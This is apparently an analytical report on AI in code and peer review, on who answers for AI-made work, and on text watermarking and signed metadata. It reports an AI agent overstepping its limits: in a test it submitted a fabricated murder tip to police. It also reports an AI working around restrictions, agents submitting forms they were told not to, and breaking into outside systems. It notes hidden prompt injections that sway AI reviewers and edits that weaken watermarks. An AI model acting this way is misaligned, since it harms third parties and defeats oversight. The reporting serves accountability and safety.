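Of the reviewers under the looser rule who answered, 36.5% admitted using an LLM in at least one way the rule forbade, such as asking it to find a paper's weaknesses or to write the review. Some may only have asked for a question to put to the authors, which delegates much less judgement than copying a verdict, but all of them let an LLM do some of the work that the conference had reserved for people. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the rule allowed.

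### What code reviewers now have to cover

Software developers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main program. AI has greatly increased the amount of code that needs review. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to keep up at the same pace.

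*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how one team at Anthropic has moved most of the reading in code review to machines. Claude tests its own change, and an agent that didn't write the change reviews it. More agents then look for bugs and security problems, and a classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

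From June to September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later reversed fell by over 40%. This suggests the process handles ordinary bugs well. The evidence is weaker for subtle bugs, because a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. Claude both writes and reviews the code, so a flaw it tends to overlook could get past several checks. Running the program is a more independent check, unless Claude also wrote the tests.

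A person who approves such a change may not know the surrounding code well either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team as saying that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head.

Anthropic now lets agents make the final decision too. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its announcement of an earlier AI review tool, said that approving changes was "still a human call". In November 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reported on a new service in which agents can approve changes as well as review and fix them. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

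### Who reviews AI-written code

Public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, give a broader picture. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests and found that 61% received no review at all. This sounds alarming, but it mostly reflects which projects use agents. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the AI-written ones were slightly more likely to get a review:

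| Who reviewed the pull request | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI | 41% | 35% |
| Only people | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 24% | 14% |

People reviewed the AI-written and human-written pull requests at similar rates, about 30% and 31%. But about a quarter of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written code.

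People have since begun to review more of this code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of accepted AI-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written code was 21.5%. Whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as its author or its reviewer. The developer's review was a real check if they knew what the code was supposed to do and read it closely, but no second person checked the code.

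These studies count only AI reviewers that post under their own names, so someone who pastes a change into a chatbot, reads "looks good" and clicks "approve" would count as a human reviewer. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with code, so the high rates in peer review are the closest evidence. The problem probably extends beyond science. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and over half reported hiding AI use and presenting its output as their own.

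### When everyone knows AI is involved

Reviewers can also rely too much on an AI they use openly. Suppose the reviewer in the two-check example reads the AI's report first. In half the cases where the report lists no problems, she approves the work without looking any further. The two checks together then miss 12% of flaws, the same as when she secretly copied half her verdicts.

Over-reliance is easier to correct, though, because the reviewer's manager knows that she saw the report and can ask her to look at the work before reading the report. If she consults the AI secretly, the manager has no reason to change anything.

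*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of over-reliance in code review. The study followed 400 people as they reviewed AI-written pull requests over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

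Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had got used to approving AI code and were checking it less carefully. But the agents also received updates during those months, and if their code improved, reviewers should approve more of it and comment less. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of a growing backlog rather than slower reading.

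Later evidence is mixed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the rise in approvals remained after accounting for the date and size of each change, but did not find the expected shift to more perfunctory comments before approvals rose. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. People may have been examining the AI's code more carefully, or it may have needed more corrections. On this evidence, some reviewers have probably become too trusting, but careless approval hasn't become the norm.

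### The case for AI reviewers

Human review was never as good as the two-check example assumes. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which organisers of a machine learning conference deliberately put a flaw into a paper, and only 1 of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4, now a very old model, could find some flaws of this kind. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* reports that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other.

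Reviewers are also short of time. Submissions to ICML grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Anthropic says in its account of its earlier review tool that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. After it introduced the tool, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Not every comment identifies a real bug, but an increase that large is hard to dismiss.

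If a tired reviewer misses 60% of flaws and an AI misses 20%, the authors get a better review when she secretly hands the whole job to the AI. But if the conference or company has already run the same AI, her AI-written review adds nothing. That organisation would do better to run the AI openly and ask her to look for what it missed. Even at her tired rate, she would cut the share of flaws missed from 20% to 12% if her misses were independent of the AI's.

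Openly offered AI help has worked well in at least one trial. At ICLR in 2025, organisers gave reviewers optional AI feedback on about 20,000 reviews, after the reviewers had formed their own views and written them up. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised versions were longer, and judges who didn't know which version was which found them more informative.

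AI reviewers may also follow instructions hidden in a paper, a weakness that people mostly don't share. ICML's hidden instructions worked more than 80% of the time on most of the models the organisers tested. An author could use the same method to hide an instruction to praise the paper. If the human reviewer uploads that PDF to a chatbot, the instruction could distort both the AI review and the human one.

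### What a record needs to show

Two names or two approvals are not enough to show that an AI review and a human review were separate. The record should also include the model and version used for the AI review, its instructions and full output, and whether the same model wrote the work. Readers can then judge whether the AI was checking its own work.

The most important fact to record about a human review is whether the person reached a judgement before seeing the AI's. A system can establish this as PrivacyAlign does, by showing the AI's report only after the person has committed to a verdict. The record should keep that first verdict, with its time and reasons, alongside any later revision. It should also list which parts of the work the person examined, since someone who approves a 4,000-line change after reading 200 lines has checked only those 200.

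The reviewer should also state any other AI they used and what they used it for. The two reviews are still separate if the reviewer used a chatbot only to correct their English, but not if they asked it for the main weaknesses. For code, the record should show whether the reviewer asked the agent to write it.

Saving the verdict first doesn't prove the reviewer reached it alone, because she could have consulted a chatbot in another window. An organisation can test for this by occasionally planting flaws that its AI is known to miss. In the two-check example, a reviewer who did her own work would catch about 16 of 20 such flaws, while one who copied the AI half the time would catch about 8. In practice, flaws that the AI misses may also be harder for people to catch, so the organisation would first need to measure how many a reviewer catches when someone has made sure she isn't using AI.

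## Who answers for work of unknown origin

When a flaw gets past every check and does harm, holding someone to account requires noticing the flaw, tracing it to whoever or whatever caused it, judging what the people involved knew, and correcting the cause. A reader can often notice a flaw without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work, but the other three steps usually depend on knowing that.

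Suppose a consulting firm finds an invented statistic in a report that one of its analysts signed. The sentence would read the same whether she or a chatbot made up the number. If she did, she knew it was false, and the firm should recheck the 40 reports she has written and probably dismiss her. If the chatbot did and she didn't check, she may have honestly believed it. The firm should then also recheck the 900 reports for which her colleagues used the same chatbot, and dismissing her would leave the chatbot in use.

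### The Philadelphia tip

In July 2026 an AI model sent police a false tip about a real murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this and several other cases without naming the organisations involved. Philadelphia's police department identified itself in a statement the same day.

Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It filled in the tip form for an open case, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street from the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page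 contained no description of a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

The police department's email system marked the notification as spam, so no officer read it. This prevented a wasted investigation but also kept anyone there from noticing the fault. Anthropic had the whole episode in its logs but found it only on 28 September, 72 days later. It had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving the tests it considered lower-risk until last. The volume of records helps explain the delay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one incident, so the company widened the search to about 481 million.

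Once Anthropic found the tip, it was easy to trace, because the log showed which model had sent it and during which test. The police had only an anonymous statement in the first person. A detective who read it would have had no reason to look for an AI company, and might have spent days looking for the witness.

Anthropic waited another nine days, until 7 October, to tell the police. It said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, but Novaknown points out that Anthropic had shut the test down on the day it found the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". I think they were right about the last nine days, because they didn't need a technical review to remove a false statement from a murder file.

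The cause of the tip is harder to establish. Anthropic's instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid sending forms. Someone at Anthropic had left that gap, and Claude then invented a sighting. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and that it is changing Claude's training to reduce this.

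Persistence doesn't explain the tip well, because Claude had no restriction to get around. A clearer instruction might well have prevented it. But in a related test, Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the final step, and it still submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. Better instructions wouldn't fix that. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This was sensible because it works whichever explanation is right.

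### What a label would have changed

No officer opened the message, so the words "written by AI" at the top would have gone unread in the spam folder. A machine-readable label would have been more useful, because the tip form could have rejected the submission, and the rejection might have alerted Anthropic that night.

If the message had reached a detective, the words "written by AI" could have been misleading in a different way. A witness might use a chatbot to translate a tip, so a police force that discarded every labelled message would lose real evidence. The detective would have needed to know that an automated agent had sent the message, that there was no witness, and which company was running the agent. With that information, the police could have contacted Anthropic the next day.

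A rule asking people to label their AI messages probably wouldn't have prompted anyone to label this one, because Anthropic didn't expect this test to contact the police. The browser software would have had to label every request automatically.

### Invented citations and a refunded report

The tip had no signature. In most professional work somebody has signed, and courts and clients have held that person or firm responsible.

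The largest body of evidence comes from courts, because LLMs sometimes invent legal decisions and lawyers sometimes cite them without looking them up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, up from the 712 reported eleven months earlier in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

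The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter so far. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. The true fall may be smaller, because rulings can reach the database late. The database now holds 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than it did at the end of 2025.

An entry doesn't always mean a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. The median court-ordered payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. In 466 of the 587 entries, nobody had established which AI tool the lawyer used. Courts could still act, because a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents whatever produced them.

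The legal cases below come from Vaquill and from Charlotin's database.

| Who answered for the work | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Invented cases, then misleading statements to the court | $5,000 penalty |
| A Colorado lawyer, 2023 | Found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
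| A Georgia prosecutor, 2026 | Invented and misrepresented cases | Six-month ban from the state's Supreme Court; the trial court's order vacated |
| Lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Did not disclose AI use when correcting their errors | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| A Quebec arbitrator, 2026 | Based an award on sources that did not exist | Award annulled |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Invented references and a false quotation in a government report | Repaid the final instalment of its fee |

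The Deloitte report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed the computer system that Australia's government uses to penalise people on welfare benefits. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a GPT-4o tool. The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood, and didn't publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors. The government didn't need to know the cause to get money back, since the firm had sold it a report with false references. Other clients would want to know, because they might have reports produced with the same tool.

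Origin also affects the punishment. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the judges wrote that the lawyers might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised. The lawyers were responsible for the work because they had signed it, but the courts still considered the use of AI when judging what they knew and how honest they had been.

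### Responsibility by signature or by origin

There are two main positions on how to assign responsibility for work that AI may have done. Under responsibility by signature, whoever signs a piece of work answers for it, and nobody else needs to know how they made it. Under responsibility by origin, people must disclose AI involvement, so that others can decide how carefully to check the work and can trace its faults to a particular system.

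The case for holding the signer responsible is that a court or employer can do it without an AI detector. It gives nobody a reason to hide AI use, and it already applies to a law firm partner who signs a junior's draft. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a US court rule that takes this approach, requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. According to Vaquill, the appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify their AI use but chose not to adopt one.

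A fine gives the lawyer a reason to check citations, but it doesn't identify which product needs repair. Vaquill found that some of the tools behind the errors were sold specifically to lawyers. Their makers could fix them more easily if courts recorded which tool had failed and how.

A signature is also inadequate when the work is supposed to be someone's own testimony. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) recounts an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The appeal judges condemned the practice, and the police force took the officer off frontline duty. Even if the mother had read and signed the statement, the court would still not have had her own account.

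The main weakness of responsibility by origin is that it relies on disclosure, which can put honest people at a disadvantage. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. When enforcement is weak, the rule therefore rewards people who keep quiet.

I think a signature is the better default for deciding who is liable for a piece of work, and a record of its origin is the better basis for fixing problems. An organisation can require both, but both are harder to rely on when there is more work than anyone can read.

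### More work than anyone can read

Suppose a company's AI agents make 2,000 changes a day to its customer records, 1% of the changes are faulty, and one employee has to sign for them all. If she has time to read 40, chosen at random, she will come across a faulty one on only about a third of days. She signs the other 1,960 unread, and these include nearly all of the day's 20 faulty changes.

Under responsibility by signature, she answers for all 20, although on average she could have caught fewer than one, and a heavier penalty won't make her read faster. Elish (2019) called this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up sensors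 caused the autopilot to disconnect. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

Most of the lawyers in Charlotin's database are in a different position, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and can decline to sign a brief. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a less clear-cut case. A court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 personally for quotations that didn't exist but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. This looks fair, since the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had first "corrected" the brief by just deleting the quotation marks. If courts always spared firms with a policy, though, a firm could write one, give its staff too much to check, and leave them to pay the fines.

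Disclosure doesn't solve the employee's problem either, because all 2,000 changes would carry the same AI label and she still wouldn't know which 40 to read. A fuller record that included the model version would help later. If 15 of the 20 faults came from one version, the company could withdraw that version and recheck only its work.

She could reasonably sign a narrower statement. If she reads 40 random changes and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the day's changes are faulty. That is weak assurance, and her manager would have to decide whether it is good enough. The manager should answer for the unread changes because he or she chose to give one reader 2,000 changes a day. Likewise, when agents approve their own company's code and no human signs, the manager who chose that arrangement should answer for the code.

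### False accusations and false excuses

Once undisclosed AI use becomes an offence, people who did their own work can be accused of it. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in the previous year, about 90% of them involving AI. The university dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals. Some students had to hand over handwritten notes and internet search histories to defend themselves. Even a detector with a low error rate will flag some innocent students, and few people keep evidence that they wrote something unaided.

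A court that holds lawyers responsible for the filings they sign mostly avoids the problem of unknown origin. It can check whether a cited case exists, and a lawyer whose citations are correct has nothing to defend. A university can't judge an essay this way because it wants to know what the student can do.

People can also disown their own work or words by blaming AI. In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about its driving software were authentic, arguing that Musk was often a target of deepfakes. The judge rejected this argument because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said.

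Blaming AI can help someone even when it doesn't remove their responsibility. A lawyer who deliberately made up a case would now do better to blame a chatbot, because courts treat carelessness more leniently than fraud. Without a record of which tool the lawyer used, the court would struggle to disprove the excuse. I know of no proven example of this. The false excuses that courts have recorded tend to blame someone or something other than AI, such as the Colorado lawyer's intern. Charlotin's database also includes a lawyer who blamed viruses and malware.

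### Disclosure rules in software projects

Open-source software projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to write rules that work without an employer's authority. The Linux kernel project has a human contributor sign off on the code and take responsibility for it, and asks the contributor to disclose the tools used. Other projects differ mainly in how much weight they give to the code's origin.

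In 2025, QEMU, which makes software for emulating computers, banned code believed to come from AI. Its contributors have to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its maintainers thought nobody could confidently do that for AI output while its copyright status was unsettled. Fedora, a version of Linux, allows AI help. Its 2025 policy holds contributors fully responsible for what they submit and requires them to disclose when a significant part comes unchanged from an AI tool.

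Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, introduced mandatory disclosure of AI use in August 2025 for a more practical reason. He was willing to coach an inexperienced programmer through a bad submission because the programmer might learn from it, but coaching is wasted on someone who will only paste the comments back into a chatbot. This is a good argument for disclosure even when the contributor accepts full responsibility, because reviewers' time is limited.

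Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, made the best-known argument against expecting much from disclosure rules in a mailing-list debate in January 2026. He objected that people who send in careless AI code won't label it, so documentation can't keep it out, and he wanted the kernel's rules to treat AI as just another tool. Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, replied that LLMs differ from earlier tools because they let people produce far more patches that look plausible but are bad. Torvalds is right that a disclosure rule won't stop a dishonest contributor, but it can help maintainers work with honest ones, and it gives the project a clear reason to exclude someone who turns out to have lied.

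### Identifiers for agents

These rules apply to people who submit work. An agent that fills in forms across the web may never see them, which is why some researchers want agents to carry identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up information about it, and after an accident, an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact. Chan and colleagues compare this to identifying a particular aircraft as well as its model. They think IDs are most justified when a system spends money or contacts people.

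Part of the technology already exists. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, backs a method called Web Bot Auth. An AI agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature using a published key. OpenAI has used such signatures for its ChatGPT agent. They show which company's software sent a request, but not which model was involved or whether a person approved the action.

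Website owners have a commercial reason to want AI agents identified, because they could then block or charge them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an assistant acting on a customer's instructions has the customer's permissions and shouldn't have to be distinguishable from the customer. Both companies were protecting their businesses, since Amazon has its own shopping tools. But Perplexity's objection has some force, because a dominant shop could use identifiers to shut out rival assistants. An identifier that led back to the customer would also threaten the customer's privacy.

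That privacy argument is much weaker when no customer is involved, as in Anthropic's test. An identifier could have named the company and the test run without revealing anything about a private person.

Identifiers won't expose people determined to hide their use of AI. A fraudster can leave the identifier off, and someone who copies a chatbot's answer into a form by hand sends a request that looks like anyone else's, so a missing identifier doesn't prove that a person wrote the message. Identifiers would be most useful for accidents like the Philadelphia tip, where the operator had no reason to hide what it was running.

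## Marking AI output at the source

A developer can mark an AI's work as the AI produces it, so that nobody has to guess its origin. The developer knows how to find this mark, whereas detectors such as Pangram look for an AI's style, which can change with each new model. The two main kinds of mark are watermarks, which are part of the content, and signed metadata, which is a record attached to a file. Watermarks can identify long AI-written text fairly well, but neither kind can show that an annotator copied a chatbot's choice between two answers.

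### Counting favoured words

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes only how the software picks, so developers can add one without retraining the model.

The green and red words in the earlier example come from a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. With a secret key, it works like this:

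1. The software combines the key with the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green part, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a red part. The same key and previous token always produce the same split.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ.
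4. The software picks the next token using the adjusted probabilities, then returns to step 1.

A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of choosing a green word over a red one by about 7.4. If the two words would otherwise be equally likely, the software picks the green one 88% of the time. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack", it will still write "Obama" more than 99% of the time when that word is red. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several words would do.

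To test a text, someone with the key recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. They don't need the model. If G of the T tokens are green, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the square root is how much that number typically varies by chance. With γ = 0.5, a text with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a z of 4.2, while a text with 13 out of 20 has the same share of green tokens but a z of only 1.3.

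| Tokens in the text | Green tokens (65%) | z | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | 1 in 8 |
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In their test on news-like passages of 200 tokens, this threshold caught 98.4% of the marked passages. In most of the passages it missed, the model had few choices, often because it was reciting something it had memorised. A person who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green can cause a false positive by pushing up the count, so the researchers recommend counting a repeated phrase only once.

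This test can't show whether an annotator's click on A came from a chatbot. Even if the chatbot's "A" counted as one green token, z would be 1, the highest score a single token can have. The tester also couldn't tell whether the token was green, because that depends on the token before it in the chatbot's reply, which the annotator never submitted.

### Keeping the odds the same

Favouring green words makes them more common than they would otherwise be in the model's output. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this on average. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) describes the method as a tournament between candidate words, whose result depends on a key and the few preceding tokens.

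Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "overcast" or "grey". In a simplified tournament with one round, the software draws two words from the model, with repeats allowed, and uses the key to score each word 0 or 1. The word with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so it appears 75% of the time. The scores depend on the preceding words, so in another sentence they may be reversed, and "overcast" would then appear only 25% of the time.

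Over many sentences, each word still appears half the time, so a reader notices nothing. But someone with the key would find that 62.5% of the chosen words scored 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. When only one word is possible, both draws produce it, so the key has no effect. SynthID-Text strengthens the signal by using more rounds.

Google added SynthID-Text to its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and believed it was the first company to use a text watermark at scale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). In a live trial published in *Nature* that year, researchers compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. They found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). This is strong evidence that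 the watermark doesn't noticeably harm answers, but the ratings don't measure how often a detector would find it after people had edited and shared the text.

Watermarking may still make a chatbot's answers more similar when it is asked the same question many times, because the software's choices are less random if the key and the preceding words stay the same. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, limits how much randomness the watermark can use up. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, in the company's tests, textGrain's watermark was detected in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, which leaves less choice of words.

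The French developer Mistral restores variety by choosing among several hidden sets of keys. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) reports detecting 91 to 95% of marked 256-token responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. Mistral found that its method beat textGrain and SynthID-Text with a similar loss of variety. OpenAI found that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID. An independent test of all three methods on the same edited, everyday text would be more useful than either company's comparison.

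### Who marks what

By late 2026 most of the largest Western AI developers had started marking their output or had promised to. Google marks most of the text, images, audio and video its AI generates with SynthID, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. In November its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks worldwide for all its recent models. Anthropic had not finished adding them to older models, particularly when customers use those models through other companies' cloud services. It also attaches signed metadata to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images.

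OpenAI marks text more selectively. In October it said it would introduce watermarks over the following weeks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union. Business customers who use its models through their own software can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default. OpenAI marks images with SynthID and signed metadata, and since July it has put SynthID in supported audio, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

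OpenAI can test for its own watermark in text submitted by the contractors who train its models, but a contractor outside the EU who secretly uses ChatGPT will probably submit unmarked text. A contractor who secretly uses Claude is more likely to submit marked text, but OpenAI has no key to test for that watermark.

Access to the detectors is limited. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, journalists, independent researchers, educational organisations and similar groups, and to businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. A company that wants to check its annotators' work doesn't clearly qualify for access to either detector. A detector for one developer's watermark also won't find another's, and running several developers' detectors would add up their false positives, as happened when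 Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 style detectors together.

Outsiders can't easily confirm a watermark without the key. Desyatirikov tried a published method that involves prompting a model to choose among a few words after many different sequences of digits and looking for patterns a watermark would cause. The method detected SynthID-Text on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked himself, but it found nothing in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has a watermark.

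A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that was absent from two Claude models without a watermark. After Anthropic added watermarks to those two models, one showed a pattern of the same size. This suggests that the watermark caused the pattern, but Fable had refused many of the requests, and an unwatermarked model from another developer showed an equally large pattern. The planned test was therefore inconclusive. Failing to find a watermark this way doesn't show that a model lacks one, and a regulator would need access to the key to check a company's statement properly.

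### Signed metadata

Images, documents and other files can contain metadata, which is information about the file stored alongside its contents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the main standard for signing this metadata. People often call a C2PA record a Content Credential.

The software that makes or edits a file writes a record of what it did, such as generating an image with an AI model. It also calculates a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the content. The company responsible for the software signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate shows which company owns that key. If someone later changes the content or the record, the check fails.

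A valid signature therefore proves that the key's holder signed that record for that content, and that nobody has altered either since. It doesn't prove that the record is complete or true. Suppose an annotator reads a chatbot's answer and types it into a word processor that signs files. The signed record could correctly show which program saved the document and when, but not where the sentences came from.

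A missing signature proves nothing, because many programs never add one and ordinary steps like uploading an image to a website can remove it. When OpenAI's public checker finds neither metadata nor a watermark, it reports no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image.

OpenAI marks images with both metadata and watermarks because metadata can hold more detail and watermarks survive more changes. But most annotation work consists of text and clicks in a web form, and copying a sentence from a signed document doesn't copy the signature. Signed metadata would be more useful for the review records described earlier, where an organisation could sign an AI's full report along with the model's version and the time.

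### When marks fail

Editing weakens a text watermark because it replaces some of the generated words that carry it. *China Science Daily* reported that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, textGrain's detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words were changed, and to 17% when a quarter were. People also edit text for ordinary reasons, so a missing watermark isn't evidence that someone tried to hide AI use.

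Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no watermark. The watermark usually comes from the software that picks each word, and whoever runs the model controls that software. A strict watermarking rule for commercial chatbots could therefore lead people who want to hide AI use to choose unmarked models.

Watermarks, like detectors of AI prose, depend on who chose the words, so text in which someone explains an AI's judgement in their own words carries no mark. When a person asks Claude to fix only grammar and punctuation, Anthropic expects Claude to make too few changes for a reliable mark. If the person writes in Arabic and has Claude translate the text into English, the whole translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though the ideas are the person's.

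Unmarked work can still be AI work, just as work that passes a detector can. If 35 of 100 written answers come from AI, half of those come from models that add a watermark, and the test finds 80% of the watermarked answers, then about 21 of the 86 answers it doesn't flag will be AI work.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest of three important laws on marking. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires generative AI providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

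The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply. According to a guide from CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, the code's marking measures include signed metadata and watermarks, and companies can also choose to keep logs or digital fingerprints of what their systems generate. The code doesn't name C2PA, but the media standards body IPTC (2026) believes no other technology meets the code's metadata requirements. Information Age reports an exception for very short text, which would presumably cover ratings and other labels.

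The European Commission (2026) also lists spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing that fall under an exception. This makes sense for authorship, but it means a missing mark doesn't prove that someone worked without AI.

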